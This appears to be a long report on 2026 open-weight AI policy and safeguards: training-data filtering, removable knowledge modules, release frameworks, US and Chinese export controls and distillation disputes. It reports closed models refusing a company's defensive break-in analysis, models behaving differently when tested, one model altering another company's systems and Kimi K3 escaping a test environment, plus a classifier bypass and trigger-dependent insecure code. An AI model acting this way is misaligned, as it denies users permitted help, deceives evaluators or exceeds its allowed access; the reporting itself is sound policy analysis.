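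Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they removed documents about biological threats from the data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small AI model then selected which of them to delete. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

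The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of material that had been removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much training as models could withstand when their safeguards were added later. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The study confirmed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't have the information and don't know where to look. Casper and colleagues add that the filter deleted many harmless documents, which could make a model less useful to biologists.

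OpenAI filtered some dangerous material out of gpt-oss's training data, but Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own study found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much compute they used to do so. Safeguards are harder to judge when a company publishes its model's weights but keeps the training recipe secret.

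Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general behaviour such as toxic language or refusing harmful requests. Nobody knows yet how well it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap matters because much of the recent evidence of growing danger from open models concerns cyber abilities. Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they can learn more from the little that gets through.

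Other researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, or to train the model so that later changes can't easily restore that knowledge. This would be convenient for a developer who has already paid for a large training run. The results so far are disappointing, because many of these methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and a small amount of further training can bring it back.

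A newer idea is to put dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can take out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method called GRAM, which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with colleagues at Anthropic. They add a few small modules to each layer of a transformer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the modified part of the layer is

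h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to this part, E₁ is the main module, which is always on, and the other Es are the modules for sensitive subjects. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a text about viruses, the virology module always learns from it. In the main experiment, the rest of the model learned from such texts only half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge should end up in the module. A fifth of the training on general text ran with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the model would work equally well with or without it. A developer could then publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted biologists on its own servers.

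Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. They trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM removed each subject about as well as filtering did. It needed one training run, while filtering needed one for each of the five versions of the model. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models lost more of the removed abilities, while the remaining abilities declined little.

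Some of these results show only partial removal. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues took out the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A filtered model did about the same (65%), presumably because stories about deadlines share a lot with other stories. Virology also shares a lot with the rest of biology, so taking out its module might leave some useful knowledge behind.

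GRAM also faced a much weaker attack than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing abilities with about 500,000 tokens, compared with 300 million in the earlier study. They expect a stronger attack to partly succeed, as it would against filtering. Their largest model was also small by current standards, since Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights. GRAM is a promising way to make filtering cheaper and more flexible, but nobody has shown that it would protect a model near the frontier.

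### A release procedure and its missing tests

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, and divides the procedure into six stages.

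To identify the risks, the developer lists ways people could misuse the model and accidents that could follow from its release. For example, a company might accidentally weaken the safeguards while adapting the model for its own use, or a flaw in one popular model might spread to thousands of products. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that a model escapes human control because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. The omission is debatable, since a developer can shut down a misbehaving closed model but not every copy of an open one.

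The developer sets thresholds in advance, with a "yellow line" for abilities that would call for extra precautions and a "red line" for those that would be unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. The thresholds should also depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. No reliable test exists for combining these factors. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment", so two developers could set different thresholds from the same evidence.

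Before training, the developer should estimate how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. Before release, it should follow OpenAI's approach with gpt-oss by modifying the model as an attacker might and comparing it with tools people already have. Auditors should have full access to the weights. The developer should repeat the affected tests after any important change to the model's data, training, architecture or tools. Models stronger than the best closed ones need the most testing, and models well below the frontier need much less.

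These tests can find dangerous abilities but can't rule them out. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly detect testing and may behave differently during it. They also note that most assessments still don't systematically compare a release with existing tools.

**Decide what to release.** The developer puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after others modify the model | Publish the weights |
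| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The choice between green and yellow depends largely on how long the safeguards will last, and there is no reliable test for that. Tse and colleagues warn that current tests can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. They recommend that developers treat estimates of remaining risk as more uncertain for open models than for closed ones.

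Their example of a careful decision is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights last, which is similar to the defender-first window in Commey's model. The Firefox attacks show that a model can go through this process and still be useful for serious attacks. They don't show that the release was a mistake, because attackers may have been able to do the same with other models.

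Tse and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences, but want developers to combine it with other measures because nobody has established which training texts produce which abilities. Developers could also encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on authorised hardware, though nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Hidden marks can help trace a modified copy back to the original, but a determined person can remove them. After release, much of the remaining control passes to hosting sites, which can check who downloads a model and watch for harmful versions.

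The developer needs an internal committee, an emergency plan and clear public documentation. Companies that adapt or host the model need their own procedures, because the developer's rules don't bind them. It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm.

The developer should also keep watching for harm after release, a task that spans several of these stages. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that methods for this are underdeveloped. Developers can study the modified versions that people post publicly, and misuse of similar closed models may offer clues. But a developer that hears of no harm still can't tell whether its assessment was right. If it later decides that the model belonged in the red zone, it can only warn people and help them defend themselves.

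## June to December 2026: Washington restricts closed models and debates Chinese open ones

While developers were still working out how to test open models, the US government began deciding who could use the strongest closed ones. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. Officials also threatened to act against Chinese open-weight models but had not restricted any by late in the year. An order to an American company takes effect within hours, but the government cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

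### The order to Anthropic

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for AI companies and the government to cooperate voluntarily on new models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences for developing or distributing AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an older law to impose a licence requirement on one company.

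Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws, and the government learned of their report.

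In a letter obtained by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block all foreigners from both models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that Lutnick feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence would exploit the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

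Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody can build a perfect safeguard. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

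Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later checked Amazon's findings, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. This check applied the marginal-risk test to a broken safeguard. If the results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome.

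### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS, the department's export-control agency, require a company to get a licence for an export that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can notify a single company of this requirement without making a public rule.

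No administration had used these powers on an AI model before. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, had covered exports of weights, but ordinary users of Fable never receive its weights; they send questions and get answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it. Lutnick also applied a regulation about a few named countries to all foreigners.

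Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly because it thought Lutnick had exceeded his authority. No court had ruled when he lifted the controls on 30 June, so the government could try the same approach again. That approach would be much harder to use against a model like Kimi K3, because US export rules generally exclude technology that anyone can already download.

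### How access came back

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to trusted partners, a group that *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a new classifier and government researchers tested it. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

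Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, lend staff to the government's testers, and set aside computing power for the testers' research.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this arrangement permanent because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

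The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more tests, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports. OpenAI was not legally required to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

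Some customers reacted by looking at open models. One start-up founder told Dawn that losing Fable made him take them seriously, and another executive said that depending on one frontier model made a product less reliable. It is hard to tell how many customers switched. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, but most of that fall must have come before the June restrictions. Closed models were also getting more expensive, and Z.ai released its strong open model GLM-5.2 at about the same time. The restrictions probably strengthened an existing trend.

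### Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July, one week after GPT-5.6 became public. It came close enough to the leading American models to shake investors' confidence in the US lead, although it was well behind them on cybersecurity tests. Investors also began to question the billions of dollars American companies were spending on data centres, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

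Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Claude Fable, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. He also accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. In September the National Security Agency and other agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

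The dates limit how much K3 could have learned from Fable 5. Fable was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot could have bought access through intermediaries for at most about 18 days before it announced K3. That is far too short to train such a large model from scratch, but long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

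In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 3.4 billion tokens. IFM trained its largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many. Distillation on that scale can't replace the main training run, but it can help a lot in the later stages, when developers use much less text and its quality matters more.

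Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could reach in a few weeks. The individual requests may look normal too. A company testing Claude before buying it might send thousands of mathematics problems, and so might a distiller. They differ mainly in what they do with the answers afterwards, on their own computers. A provider can look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts, but a careful distiller can vary both.

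Examining a finished model rarely shows whether it was distilled from another. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from the many Claude conversations posted online. Two models can also give similar answers because they trained on the same websites. Anthropic's records would be stronger evidence, but publishing them could expose customers' conversations and teach distillers how to avoid detection. Outsiders therefore have little way to check a charge like the one Kratsios made.

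When Reuters later asked about American plans to discourage the use of Chinese models, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said Beijing opposed politicising trade and technology, according to Hindustan Times. Its reply did not address how Moonshot had trained K3.

American companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Anyone who follows the licence can build on published weights, whereas Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers.

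### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in response. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to publish a letter against such restrictions. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, IBM and Palantir (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 companies and organisations. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*).

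On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed that open models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed with the signatories about security.

| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Does openness help defenders? | Attackers use advanced AI, so many teams of defenders need models of similar ability | It may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
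| Does openness improve safeguards? | Outsiders can find weaknesses and build protections, while closed models can fail unseen | Developers can't easily protect, monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public |
| What should governments do about distillation? | Use targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying, without restricting a normal technique | Use targeted measures, and crack down on industrial-scale operations |

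On defence, the two sides had different dangers in mind. The signatories wrote about cyberattacks, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports their argument. When the company tried to analyse its break-in, closed models refused to help, and it used an open Chinese model instead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, as it does with Mythos 5, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

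Amodei's main example was biology. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while a vaccination campaign takes years even if everything goes well. The letter contains no answer to this concern. Software owners can install a patch within days, so the signatories' argument is strongest for security software and weakest for models that could help create a pandemic.

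The Fable episode supports Amodei's position on safeguards, because Anthropic could add its new classifier for every user at once. Amazon's researchers found the bypass without the weights, so outsiders can examine some safeguards of closed models too. But the signatories are right that a closed model can fail in ways that only its developer could notice.

Openness alone doesn't determine how safe a model is when released. In a 2025 study cited by the Manhattan Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when common tricks for getting around safeguards were used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could evidently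 have built in stronger safeguards, though users can still remove them.

The two sides nearly agree on distillation. Both accept targeted measures, and neither proposes banning the technique. But neither defines unlawful distillation, which is hard to define when thousands of small accounts can do it and every request looks ordinary. The signatories gave no test for distinguishing it from lawful distillation, and Amodei spoke of "industrial-scale" operations without naming a threshold.

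Amodei also rejected a ban on open models. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or the Chinese army. He wanted the government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and thought the tests would eventually have to include China.

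Amodei wrote that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. K3 doesn't disprove this, because it didn't overtake the US frontier, but it came close despite the controls. If Kratsios was right about the Blackwell chips, the immediate problem was enforcement, and stricter rules wouldn't help without it. If he was wrong, Moonshot got further with permitted chips than supporters of the controls might have expected.

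Both sides had money at stake. Open models help Nvidia sell chips and help Microsoft and Google sell cloud services. All the model developers on the letter's original list already published weights, according to Tom's Hardware. DoorDash also signed, and its co-founder has said the company uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and cheap open ones put pressure on its prices. The chip controls and measures against distillation that Amodei wants would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

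The *New York Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI had signed a letter asking for the opposite. The report does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's public position, because Amodei denied only that the company had ever sought to ban open-weight models and openly supported other restrictions on Chinese developers.

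### The August testing framework

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the testing framework that followed from the June executive order. Axios reports that the government would review a new model for 30 days before its release, while the company kept the model in a high-security environment, limited which employees could use it and recorded who did. Participation is voluntary, and the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

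Reports differ slightly about Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that officials told companies the tests would not apply to open-weight models from Chinese developers, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models from American companies. If the definition Axios reported is accurate, the framework covers neither group. The official text would settle the matter, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked Trump that month to make it public.

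The exemption may matter less than it seems for Chinese open models, because Moonshot could have ignored a voluntary American programme anyway. US officials can also test an open model without its developer's help once the weights are public, as they did with K3. They only lose the chance to find problems before the public can download the model.

The exemption has a larger effect on American open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a contractor's mistake left the model connected to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy argues that this version should not be exempt from review just because people will be able to download it. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped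 from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

Critics call such reviews pointless because users can strip the safeguards from an open model after it passes. MacCarthy replies that safeguards on closed models can fail too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. A better answer is that reviewers can modify the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge what it can do without its safeguards.

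MacCarthy would also ban open models that fail. The government could order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove them and American cloud companies to stop running them, which would probably keep them out of most American businesses. These orders would not reach foreign hosting sites, and MacCarthy concedes that the United States would need China's cooperation there.

The administration resisted compulsory rules of this kind. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary.

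### Rules on chips

The binding rules issued after June concerned chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rule affects future Chinese models, open or closed, because their developers need computing power to train them.

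The government's chip policy had been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although the companies had not yet shipped any. In late 2026 members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or accessing them remotely.

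### Proposals aimed at Chinese models

Chinese open models had become popular in the United States and elsewhere before Washington decided what to do about them. The Manhattan Institute reports that they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones 36.5%. Their share of the text OpenRouter handles grew from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025, and by April 2026 Chinese laboratories had more than 45% of the weekly total. In October the three most popular models on the service were Chinese.

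These figures overstate how much of the American market Chinese developers have won. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who want to compare or switch models, and its data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Downloaded models may also go unused. But American open models were weaker competition for Chinese models than American closed ones were. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Moonshot's K2.6, released in April, scored 53.9.

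On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into this trend. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere and received classified briefings. The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price. They believe that Chinese developers are selling at a loss, with state support, to make other countries dependent on them.

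The committees compare the situation with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison fits products built around one model, since switching can take months of work. It is weaker in that a supplier can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded.

The committees also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The finding is serious, but it covers one dangerous skill and comes from a competitor of Z.ai. Epoch AI's broader comparison of cyber benchmarks still showed a gap of six to seven months.

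The committees recommend building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and working with allies. None of this is law. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans can export to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

According to the Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped that publicity would discourage companies from using the models and avoid the need for a ban, which could anger the industry or Beijing. They had not adopted the plan, and it was unclear whether it had much support.

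A disclosure rule would work only if companies knew which models they were using. Developers can modify a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside another product, so a customer may not know that the model is Chinese. Reuters found that even a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Running a Chinese open model locally keeps data away from its developer, but it doesn't remove the danger, despite what supporters often say, because the model's behaviour comes with its weights. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. Nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese government planted a backdoor (a hidden weakness that lets an attacker in) in one of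 these models. The flaws could be an accidental result of political training, but they would still expose a bank that runs the code.

Congress was also working on a bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It had advanced by early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and their leaders have promised more oversight of AI companies but have not settled on a policy for open models.

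The White House reportedly preferred banning specific Chinese models to banning all of them. Brookings opposes bans and compares them with the steep US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it argues left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese carmakers won customers in other countries. The comparison fits a ban meant to protect American companies. It is less relevant to a ban on one model that has failed a safety test, because that ban would address risks, such as help with attacks on banks, that electric cars don't pose.

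### A trade of antitrust relief for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, proposes to make American companies publish more instead. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats such as distillation. Under the proposal, a company that accepts this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk assessment.

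The idea would let start-ups plan around a promised release, while now they can only hope that OpenAI or another company publishes something useful. Hosting companies would compete to run the models, which would push prices down towards the cost of computing. The independent assessment would also give American open models the kind of review that the August framework leaves out.

The releases would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese models but weak enough to publish safely. The Manhattan Institute admits that this range is narrow. If Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, an American release would need to be about as good as a closed model of that age. Companies still earn money from those models, which may also be too dangerous to publish. A six-month delay would have put Fable 5's weights online in December 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model,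 so anyone who ran those weights without Anthropic's classifiers could have had much of what the government tried to keep from foreigners in June.

An assessor could refuse that release or ask for a weaker version, though a weaker version might not attract the developers who now use Kimi or Qwen. Data filtering or removable modules might help, but neither has been proven on models near the frontier.

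Published weights also make distillation easier, since a competitor no longer needs fake accounts to collect answers. Companies that want antitrust protection mainly to stop distillation may therefore decline to release weights in exchange for it. If they do, they will also lose protection for sharing warnings about attacks, even though those warnings would benefit the public whether or not the companies publish any weights. Congress could avoid this by protecting the sharing of urgent security information unconditionally and requiring scheduled releases only in return for protecting broader cooperation.

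## October to December 2026: China proposes licences for weights, architectures and training methods

Chinese officials were considering how to restrict exports of the country's AI models while American officials argued about how to limit the use of those models in the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that the Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft rule that would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model.

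China had gained a lot from giving such models away. That July, an official said Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains that Chinese companies won trust and users by publishing their models' weights while catching up with American companies.

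The success of these models may have made controls more likely. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. The government had similarly restricted exports of some battery-making technology in July 2025. Georgetown University's CSET, in its translation *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that technology.

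Officials began work on the AI rules in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, according to a state-media account cited in *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, an article in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. They consulted leading companies and changed some of the technical criteria as a result, though the account doesn't list which ones. The published draft is milder than the restrictions Reuters described in July, because it leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models online.

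### What the draft covers

The Commerce Ministry has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. The draft would add 40, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export 6 of the AI technologies at all and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes both lists. The prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, and advanced AI agents for defence or core government systems. The restricted technologies include AI that finds software flaws, some chip designs, software for coordinating more than 10,000 AI chips, and the core technology of leading large models. The last of these matters most for open-weight developers.

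ChinaTalk lists what counts as core technology:

- the weights
- key checkpoints
- the underlying source code
- the design of the architecture
- techniques for better training
- techniques for faster inference, meaning running the finished model

Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a company can export core technology without handing over a complete model. A company that sent only its training code to a foreign partner could therefore need a licence. The American AI Diffusion rule had required a licence for only one item on this list, the weights.

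A model's core technology is covered if the model meets any one of three criteria:

1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export, for example in overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The first number matches the one in the American rule, which the US government formally rescinded in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached it. Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips. In Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, the founder of MiniMax gives his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100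 and blames limited computing power.

ChinaTalk names four Chinese models that already exceed the size threshold of 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no models above the threshold, but ChinaTalk expects their next ones to exceed it.

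The ranking criterion is the broadest and the vaguest. The draft names no official ranking, and the existing ones often disagree. A small, cheap model could qualify because many people use it, even if dozens of models are more capable. The criterion's advantage over a fixed number is that it always covers the current leaders, however much methods improve. But a new model has no public ranking on the day its developer publishes the weights, so officials would have to rely on the developer's own tests unless the company had already offered the model online.

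A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. These models would need a licence whatever their size, even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions, one for data that is legally public and one for models that have no more than 0.1% important data in their training data and meet several other conditions.

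### Which exports would need permission

Under the draft, whether a company needs a licence depends on how it takes a restricted model abroad. The table combines the ministry's explanations.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence |
| Publishes the weights or code | Automatic licence |
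| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs an unpublished model on another company's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

China's proposal exempts online services, whereas the US order to Anthropic in June cut off foreigners who only used Claude online. Under China's exemption, foreign competitors could still collect a Chinese model's answers and use them for distillation.

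The ministry promised that companies could export under an automatic licence as soon as they reported the export. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no established procedure for granting automatic licences for technology exports. It has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A wait that long would matter little to people who want to download a model, but it would give officials advance notice of every important release.

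Unlike American export law, the Chinese draft exempts only technology that is already public and treats the first release of a restricted technology as an export. A developer would therefore need a licence, even if only an automatic one, to publish restricted technology.

The proposal is less clear about research papers. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source AI development and exempted methods that had already appeared in academic publications. The ministry did not explain how it would treat the first publication of a new method. A paper like DeepSeek's on R1 could fall under the entry for training techniques if it described a top-ten model, and its authors would need to know whether publishing it counts as open-sourcing.

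Automatic licences would not be available for the prohibited list. A company could not publish a hacking system it had developed if the system met the criteria. Akin reads the exemption for public technology as covering prohibited AI technologies too, which would exempt a tool that somebody had already put online.

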